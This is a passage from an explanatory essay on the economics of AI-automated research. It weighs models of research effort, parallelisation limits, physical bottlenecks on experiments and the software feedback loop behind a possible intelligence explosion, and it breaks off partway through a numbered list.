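So the claim holds even with fairly large errors in beta, the baseline and the growth of AI effort. It is much more sensitive to the assumption, shared by all these corrections, that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many doublings came before.

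### If extra researchers soon add little

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen without that assumption in a footnote, and credit the point to the economist Phil Trammell. Once a large AI workforce had finished the research that many can do at once, progress might depend on the logarithm of research effort:

(growth rate of A) = theta × ln(S)

Under this equation, each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it. Theta is a constant, and the equation leaves out the depletion effect.

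To compare the two equations fairly, MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that a 1% increase in effort today makes progress about 0.75% faster in both. This requires ln(S) to start at 4/3. They also assume technology is improving by 1.5% a year, not 1.25%, which makes theta 0.01125.

A ten-million-fold rise in effort adds 16.1 to ln(S), bringing it to about 17.5. Technology then improves by 0.01125 × 17.5, or 19.6% a year, 13 times the starting rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the tenfold acceleration needed to fit a century of progress into a decade and say it is "close enough that the case no longer seems clear".

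The comparison overstates the alternative, because progress reaches 19.6% a year only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold every year, ln(S) rises linearly and the rate of progress rises with it, from 1.5% to 19.6%. The rate averages about 10.6% a year, seven times the ordinary pace, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress at that ordinary pace. This result is the same whether the ordinary pace is 1.5% or 1.25%.

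Under the logarithmic equation, research effort would have to grow about 26 billion-fold, or 11-fold every year, to produce a century of progress in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, which would produce about 130 years of progress over the same period.

Adding depletion back in lowers these figures a great deal. With a beta of 2.4 and an ordinary pace of 1.25%, the logarithmic equation gives about 38 years of progress in the decade for the ten-million-fold rise and about 53 for the aggressive scenario, both well short of a century. But 38 years of progress in ten would still be almost four times the ordinary pace, and faster than TFP has grown over any long period in the American record.

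The logarithmic equation implies that technology would not improve at all if research effort were about a quarter of today's level, because ln(S) is zero at that point. But American research effort in the 1930s was less than a twentieth of its present level, and technology improved faster then than it does now. The equation therefore can't describe the past, and is useful only as a rough guide to what might happen as effort grows from today's level.

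### A limit on how much effort research can absorb

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extends this point into a general objection to standard growth models. These models allow for diminishing returns but still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast, which Trammell considers implausible. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

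Unlike a second factory, which is useful even if it makes the same goods as the first, a second research team has to find something different. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

Trammell calls the means of doing so parallelisation technology. An example is software that lets many AI agents work as a team. In his model, either researchers or this technology limits progress at any given time, whichever is scarcer. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which would explain why past data show few signs of the technology limiting progress. Rapid growth in AI effort could make the technology the limit instead.

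A rough calculation shows how much such a limit could matter. Suppose AI research effort grows fivefold a year, but research can absorb only a fixed multiple of today's effort at once, and any researchers beyond that number add nothing. With lambda at 0.75 and the usual depletion effect, the decade would bring about:

| Most effort that research can absorb | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
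| 10 times today's | 31 |
| 100 times today's | 71 |
| 1,000 times today's | 119 |
| no limit | 279 |

A century of progress in a decade would require research to use at least 400 times as much effort as it does today. Once the workforce reached the limit of what research could use, further growth would not speed up progress, whether the workforce ended up a thousand or ten million times as large.

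Better tools could raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and AI systems have advantages in coordination that people lack. Trammell points out that new copies of an AI system can start with everything the others know, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. He therefore expects a large one-time increase in this limit when machines take over from people. At present, copies of the same system share the same biases, which could hold back a team made up of them. For example, he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams.

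Trammell's objection is therefore mainly about timing. He still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion, but says the usual evidence is too incomplete to forecast when. That is a problem for the claim that a particular decade will bring a century of progress, since the same progress might instead take 30 years.

### Extrapolating beyond any observed level of effort

The two equations for the effect of extra researchers give similar results for small changes in effort but very different results for large ones. If effort rises by 10%, progress is initially 7.4% faster under the standard equation and 7.1% faster under the logarithmic one. If effort doubles, the figures are 68% and 52%. If effort rises ten-million-fold while difficulty stays the same, progress is about 180,000 times as fast under the standard equation and 13 times as fast under the logarithmic one.

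Measurements close to today's level of effort can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Historical data cover a wider range of effort, but they mix the effect of adding researchers with the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

The depletion effect requires less extrapolation than lambda, the exponent that allows for duplication. A century of ordinary progress raises TFP about 3.5-fold, roughly as much as it rose in the period from which Bloom and colleagues estimated beta. Research effort rose only about 20-fold in that period, but compressing a century of progress into a decade requires a 2,700-fold rise. Lambda is therefore the weakest part of the calculation, although the rising difficulty of ideas has received most of the attention.

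The largest results in the main table go far beyond the evidence on both counts. With 25-fold growth, TFP would rise 3,750-fold, so half an hour's work would produce about as much as a year's work does now. The equation puts no upper limit on what technology can achieve, so it gives a result for any rise in effort. Those rows are not credible as forecasts, but they show that, if the equation holds, effort could grow much more slowly than in the aggressive scenario and still be enough.

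Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how much research effort can usefully be done in parallel, and suggests an experiment. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would get the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Comparing their progress would show how many agents it takes before most of them duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. It would be easy to make some groups of agents a thousand times larger than others, which has never been possible with people. The answer for one programming problem might not hold for chemistry or medicine, where the agents would also have to share equipment.

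## What research needs besides thinking

Besides thinking, researchers need instruments, materials and people to handle them, and they have to wait for cells to grow, patients to respond and regulators to decide. How much AI could speed up discovery depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking. If laboratories then run 0.5% fewer experiments per hour of thought, the elasticity is 0.5. If they run 2% fewer, it is 2. The two inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1, meaning that a lot of one helps little without the other, and substitutes when it is above 1.

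Suppose a laboratory's output is the harmonic mean of its thinking and its experiments, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so if both inputs start at 1, output is 1. With ten times the thinking, output is 2 / (1/10 + 1), or about 1.8. As thinking grows without limit, the first fraction shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2. The table compares this laboratory with two others in which thinking replaces experiments more easily, with the number of experiments held fixed in all three.

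| Increase in thinking | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The three laboratories are hard to tell apart when thinking doubles, but after a hundredfold increase their outputs differ by a factor of 15.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits in a footnote, where they assume an elasticity of exactly 1. Because salaries make up about 70% of research spending, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow, an immediate tenfold speedup takes 3.7 times as much extra thinking as it would otherwise. To be cautious, they raise their requirement for a century of progress in a decade from a 1,000-fold increase in AI research effort to a 10,000-fold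 one.

Solving their equation exactly for steady growth gives a higher requirement, about 80,000-fold. That is still far below the ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario, which would produce about 170 years of progress in the decade even if laboratories never grew. So at an elasticity of 1, physical limits slow progress but don't change the conclusion.

The conclusion does not hold at an elasticity of 0.5. With the same weights, even unlimited thinking raises total research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade brings less than 19 years of progress. If laboratories kept growing by 4% a year, it would bring about 21. The case for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on the elasticity, or on how fast laboratories can grow.

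### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives the best-known argument for a low elasticity. Charles Jones, whose idea production function both sides use, is a coauthor. The paper starts from an observation by the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes more productive much faster than others, its products get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, with farming the standard example. The slower industries then make up more of the economy, so growth comes to depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

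Aghion and colleagues apply this to research by treating it as a set of tasks that must all be done. If AI makes some of them instantaneous, the pace of research depends on the rest. Even a superintelligence may be unable to speed up some tasks, because natural laws limit them. Power stations, for example, have improved only modestly since the Second World War, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster over the same period, but economic growth has not sped up.

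In the same model, if AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, a constant number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently faster than it would be without automation. Growth in the model can become explosive if AI takes over every task, but even a small set of tasks that AI cannot do is enough to prevent this.

Jones and Tonetti quantify this argument. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in TFP since then would not have happened. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call one of their measurements "heroic" because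 they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when.

Critics mostly dispute how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and predicts that earlier automation will raise it to at least 30%. This is one blogger's forecast, but it shows that someone can accept the weak-links argument and still expect very fast growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes production bottlenecks.

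The weak-link argument is much stronger for tasks that no amount of thinking can do, such as growing a cell culture, than for tasks that consist of thinking. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are thinking, so an AI system that matched human researchers would make them too.

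### How many tasks AI would have to take over

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much different levels of bottleneck would limit progress in a laboratory with a fixed budget. In one example, machines of all kinds initially account for a third of the spending and do half the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If those machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could bring about that improvement in only half of the machines' tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

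Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the work that people do, progress would be up to four times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require them to take over roughly half, and if they took over 90%, progress would be up to 225 times as fast. In this model, AI that is good at most research tasks helps far more than AI that is brilliant at a few.

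The 225-fold figure is based on the assumption that telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones warns that without this, such speedups would be further out of reach. If AI took over 90% of human tasks but the equipment stayed the same, the same formula would give a speedup of only about sixfold.

His main evidence for an elasticity of about 0.5 is his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The tasks were complements in every field, and in the median field they combined roughly as a harmonic mean. But the study compared teams of different people. It shows that a strong colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one, which is only indirect evidence about whether thinking can make up for missing experiments.

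Benjamin Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy isn't advancing thousands of times faster than it used to. This is good evidence that speeding up one task is not enough. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI sped up all the thinking at once, because economists with fast computers still depended on other economists' thinking, which took time.

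### Estimates from AI companies

AI research is a good place to measure substitution because its experiments are computer runs whose cost is known. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate for leading AI companies. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The data include staff numbers, wages, the rental price of AI chips and the computing power used to train models.

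They estimated the elasticity by measuring how much companies increased their computing per employee as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The result was 2.58, which means that labour and computing are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, instead of its total computing power, because a test that is informative about the newest models needs more computing as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

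The same facts can support both answers. In an invented example, a company's wages and staff numbers stay the same while computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the company now uses 100 times as much computing for research. Computing per researcher has risen 100-fold, the square of the tenfold change in relative price, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the leading models now also take 100 times as much computing to train. The company can then run only as many large experiments per researcher as before, and each costs ten times as much. It has not replaced any of them with thinking, which is now relatively cheaper, so the elasticity is 0.

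Both estimates are open to doubt. Whitfill and Wu note that accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results throughout, but a value below 1, even one this close to it, means that the inputs are complements.

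The second estimate has a worse data problem. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Once their calculation adjusts for training computing, only staff numbers and prices determine the elasticity. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

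A better test would measure how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size of a full run reliably predicts its result, the same amount of computing allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage like this would not change the elasticity, but AI researchers who kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would keep loosening the limit. Whether they do also affects how far AI research can speed itself up.

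### Ways around the limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think physical limits will not prevent a century of progress in a decade. One is that the overall rate of progress is an average across fields. Medicine and particle physics could stand still, they argue, while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough to make up for it.

This works if progress means the total amount that people discover. It works much less well for TFP, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their calculation. Suppose an economy has ten equally important industries that are complements with an elasticity of 0.5. If one becomes infinitely productive and nobody changes jobs, output rises by only 11%. If five do, output doubles. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so on the same assumptions unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. MacAskill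 and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that TFP growth is not a simple average, because an industry can shrink as it becomes more productive.

Benjamin Jones describes this as a double bottleneck. Slow tasks hold back research within a field, and slow fields hold back the economy. A century's worth of progress in mathematics would not by itself give people the living standards of the next century. Rapid progress in a few fields could still be dangerous or valuable in ways that total factor productivity does not capture, for example if it produced a new weapon.

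A better reply is that abundant thinking makes each experiment more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing, designing and analysing them. Researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

Suppose that one of 1,000 hypotheses is correct. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while designing each test to rule out half of the remaining hypotheses takes only ten. Better thinking eliminates the need for 98% of the experiments, but more thinking can't reduce the number much further, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the list. If each test takes a month and depends on the previous result, finding the answer still takes ten months.

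This suggests that the elasticity is not constant, because thinking can easily replace experiments when researchers choose them badly but can hardly replace them once researchers choose well. How much AI could gain this way depends on how wasteful today's experiments are, which probably varies a lot between fields. Simulation has a similar limit, because it is reliable only where someone has already checked it against reality. For instance, AlphaFold can replace many measurements of protein structure, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

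### Building more laboratories

AI systems could help people run more experiments if better ones are not enough. Kitano calls the cycle of generating and verifying hypotheses "the rate-limiting factor of the entire process" and expects his AI scientists to need about ten times as many experiments as current research. He suggests using chips that carry tiny amounts of fluid or imitate human organs, so that each test uses less material.

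At an elasticity of 0.5, even ten times as many experiments would fall well short of delivering a century of progress in a decade. With unlimited thinking, that pace would require laboratory capacity to grow by about 90% a year, or roughly 630-fold over the decade. Capacity here includes any improvement that makes experiments cheaper or more informative, so the number of laboratories would not need to grow 630-fold.

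MacAskill and Moorhouse give two rough estimates of how fast automated industry could expand. In one, highly automated factories spend most of their capacity building more factories and double in number every two and a half years. If laboratories grew that fast, their capacity would rise only 16-fold in a decade, and even with unlimited thinking, the decade would produce about 42 years of progress. In the other, a $100,000 robot does the work of five people who each earn $50,000, and pays for itself in less than six months. If robots multiplied that quickly and laboratories kept up, capacity would grow more than fast enough.

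The robot estimate assumes that robots can already do skilled manual work, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person. Until robots improve, AI systems would have to direct human technicians, whose numbers cannot double every year for long. The physical limits are therefore likely to matter most in the first years after AI matches human researchers at thinking, before laboratory capacity has caught up.

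### Mathematics and drug development

These limits affect some fields far more than others. A mathematician needs little besides time to think, and a computer can check many proofs. Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligence could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

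The table illustrates the difference using invented shares of spending and an elasticity of 0.5. It shows the factor by which research output could rise if thinking became free and unlimited. In the last column, the field also spends the saved salaries on more experiments and equipment at today's prices.

| Share of spending that pays for thinking | Most that output can rise with the same equipment | Most that output can rise if savings buy equipment |
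|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in a mostly theoretical field | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 70% | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 30%, as in a field dominated by experiments | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

Drug development also involves waiting, which money cannot always shorten. Testing whether a drug prevents relapse within five years takes five years. A long trial delays each drug but doesn't limit how many drugs companies can test at once. If AI systems proposed a hundred good drugs and companies could run a hundred trials side by side, patients would get all of them after one delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that fixed lags of a few years would postpone the acceleration but not cancel it. But when each trial depends on the result of the last, the delays add up, and ten five-year trials take 50 years.

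If one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, a system that could identify the successful ones in advance would yield ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials. That is the most that choosing better candidates could gain, and it would require predicting effects that researchers now discover only by giving the drug to people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for fast progress in biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task when other things are also scarce, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argued that much of that progress comes from a few discoveries, such as new ways of measuring or editing cells, often made by small groups of talented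 researchers. More talent could therefore produce many more of these discoveries, and the new tools would speed up other experiments.

Amodei accepted that cells grow at their own speed and that clinical trials are slow, but argued that trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work. This is partly right, because a trial needs only about a ninth as many patients to detect an effect three times as large. But rare side effects still require many patients, and diseases that progress slowly still require long trials.

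His argument is compatible with Benjamin Jones's model, in which millions of AI geniuses bring a tenfold speedup only if they can take over about half of what human researchers do. Amodei imagined AI systems that do nearly all of a biologist's work, with robots or people carrying out their experiments. Those systems would meet that condition, but in the model, a tenfold speedup would still require the experiments themselves to become far more productive.

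Approval delays are different because people can change the rules that cause them. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the main trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. AI systems could not shorten that notice period just by thinking faster, but a government could change the requirement.

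### Automating research or everything else

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by speeding up R&D. They argue against the view, which they find in Amodei's essay and elsewhere, that AI will affect the economy mainly through faster R&D.

Their case rests partly on an estimate that R&D has historically contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, which summarises and criticises their post. The estimate covers only formal R&D. New technology also depends on infrastructure, tools and the workers who put inventions to use, so technological progress as a whole could still account for a large share of that growth.

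Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They say most of a researcher's tasks are not reasoning problems and require the ability to act independently, work with images and other kinds of data, and stay coherent over long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and automating all of those would be worth far more than automating research alone.

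Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Erdil and Barnett wrote, so some of the obstacles they listed have shrunk. Even if research does not become AI's largest source of income, as they argue, it could still speed up greatly. Their argument has more bearing on the order of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an explosion of research to come first and to bring about the robots and factories. If AI instead spreads through most jobs while it takes over research, the period in which thinking is abundant but the people and machines needed for experiments are scarce would be shorter.

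## Whether AI research effort can speed its own growth

Unlike findings in other experimental fields, findings in AI research can enlarge the field's own workforce. Discovering how a gene works advances biology without adding biologists. But if AI researchers find a way to run the same system with half the computation, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips and have them look for the next improvement. In this *software feedback loop*, AI systems improve AI software, which yields more or better AI systems to do the same work.

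In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether it would follow depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. AI research effort can grow quickly even if AI does nothing to improve AI, because companies buy more chips and people improve the software. But in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios for the decade from 2025, it grows at least 12-fold a year without that feedback and at least 50-fold a year with it.

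### When the loop speeds up

Ord explains the condition using the idea production function. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, C. If AI systems do all the research, research effort is compute times efficiency. Putting C × A in place of S gives

(growth rate of A) = alpha × C^lambda × A^(lambda − beta)

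Ord's equation gives the amount A rises each year rather than its growth rate, so his exponent on A is 1 + lambda − beta.

Better software now supplies more researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on lambda, but it also uses up the easier improvements, which slows progress by an amount that depends on beta. If a company adds no chips, efficiency growth speeds up when lambda is larger than beta, slows down when lambda is smaller, and stays at the same percentage every year when the two are equal.

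The table shows three cases with a lambda of 1. In each, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Beta | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.15 times | 20 years |

A feedback loop that slows down on a fixed stock of chips can still have a large effect if the stock grows. With lambda at 1 and beta at 1.2, the equation implies that efficiency eventually grows five times as fast as computing power, measured with continuous compounding. If a company doubled its chips every three years, its software would in the long run become 32 times as efficient in the same period. The condition on lambda and beta therefore determines only whether software progress can accelerate without more chips.

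### Why the economy's beta does not settle the matter

With the whole-economy values of 0.75 for lambda and 2.4 for beta, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last, and the loop would soon die out. But that beta describes total factor productivity, and beta depends on the scale used to measure technology. If one doubling on a scale for AI software stood for ten doublings of efficiency, beta would be ten times as high, although improvements would be no harder to find.

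TFP is a compressed scale of this kind. It has only slightly more than tripled in the United States since the 1930s, while chips became millions of times denser in less time. The loop depends on how hard it is to double the efficiency of AI software, and only data on software can show that.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio of lambda to beta, which they call the returns to research effort. When a field progresses steadily, this ratio is the number of times its software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Returns above 1 mean that a fully automated loop would accelerate.

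*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the returns for five kinds of software. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Software | Returns to research effort |
|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by how little experience a system needs | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 1.28 to 6.90 |
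| Programs that find the best use of limited resources (linear programming) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has the best data, and its returns are close to those at which each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. With a standard error of 0.15, the returns could be slightly above 1. Only the programs for logical conditions have a range entirely above 1, and they do not do AI research. An accelerating loop is therefore possible, but the evidence does not make it likely.

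Later estimates are somewhat higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill on three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three intervals still include values below 1. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

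Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate what would happen after full automation. They average the three areas, which gives a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, then after about 17 months software would be improving ten times as fast as at the start.

A lambda of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with the duplication effect. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. Economists usually assume that lambda is at most 1. If lambda is 1 and the returns stay the same, beta has to fall to about 0.72, and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. If lambda is 0.75, again with the same returns, it takes about 30 months. The loop still accelerates in both cases because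 the ratio of lambda to beta is unchanged, but it accelerates more slowly because the difference between them is smaller.

A lower lambda also means that software has to improve much more before progress is ten times as fast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency must rise about 370-fold, compared with about 3,900-fold if lambda is 1 and 61,000-fold if it is 0.75. The smallest of these increases has a precedent, since better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. Nobody knows whether the larger increases are possible.

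The historical estimates may also be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period they cover, so part of the apparent gain from research may have come from larger experiments. Some inventions help large systems much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make the true returns higher.

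### Each round takes time

When lambda is larger than beta, Ord's equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. With beta at 0.8 and a first doubling of one year, for example, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since something would stop the process first. He objects that, even in principle, the equation would produce such a date only if improvement were continuous. In practice AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time because someone has to design, train and test the new system before it can help build the next one.

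Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and each six-month round adds the square of the current ability. The ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after two and a half years. In the corresponding continuous equation, it becomes infinite after six months. With rounds of fixed length, growth can be far faster than exponential, but the ability is always finite because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

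Growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who studied the question in 1985. In the example, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. These AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

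The doublings could instead take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The first ten doublings take almost 6 years, and the first thousand take about 15. After two doublings, nobody could tell this case from Solomonoff's. Ord concludes that data from a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for infinity. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not be a sign of it, because growth that rises steadily in this way never reaches infinity.

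Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Replacing the machines that print chips takes decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools within seconds, but the underlying model stays the same, so such gains would probably run out soon. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one.

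A minimum length for each round would keep growth from becoming infinite, but it gives little reason to expect the acceleration to be mild. If the rounds in Solomonoff's example could not be shorter than a month, computers would be doubling in speed every month after about four years, which is roughly a 4,000-fold increase each year. Ord therefore expects growth to rise from the pace set by human researchers to a much faster but steady one, then slow down as the software approaches its limits.

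### More copies and better copies

Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It assumes that a larger number of weak researchers is equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026, drops this assumption for research as a whole.

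Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in his main calculation.

If only AI's efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. With AI able to do half of the tasks, research could become at most about six times as fast, even if running AI took no compute. With three quarters of the tasks, the limit would be about 35 times. If only AI's capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. When a company's chips can do ten times as much work as its human staff, total research cannot exceed 11 times what the staff could do alone, no matter how many tasks AI learns. Research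 can therefore accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he pools four estimates to get a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, with continuous compounding, gives returns of 1.07. That is barely above the threshold, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that this method probably greatly overstated the returns for chess.

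Tadepalli's result also depends on which evidence he uses. Three of the four estimates concern the cost of training a model, but the number of copies depends on the cost of running one. His only estimate of running costs is the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the prices of open-weight models. Using it alone would raise the returns to about 1.36. He pools it with the others because it comes from few models over a short period.

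No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly. He starts from the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

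This estimate depends on the assumptions that longer tasks are always harder for AI and that research resembles the test tasks. But choosing which experiment to run may take a person only an hour and still be too hard for a system that can complete week-long programming tasks. Tadepalli's wide interval for the capability returns, from 0.60 to 8.22, reflects some of this uncertainty. The interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52.

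When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. In his model, whether the loop accelerates depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains of this kind, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

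That conclusion concerns the long run, and the limit may be different at first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, the company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company with a few thousand human researchers would then have far more AI labour than the automated tasks could use. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI cannot do would hold research back at first, and efficiency would become the limit only after AI had taken over most of those tasks.

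His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, although Whitfill and Wu could not rule out that a shortage of computing power alone would stop the loop. The model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe research that AI has fully automated.

### The calculation for today's systems

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026, revised 15 September), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether the loop in which AI helps improve AI is already accelerating. In their model, both AI systems and people do research. They use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that speeds up without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

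Their answer is that the feedback is "not currently strong enough". The calculation behind it has three steps:

1. They take the efficiency of training algorithms to have tripled each year. Research effort, which includes both staff and the computing used for experiments, also roughly tripled. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about one doubling of efficiency, so the returns are 1.
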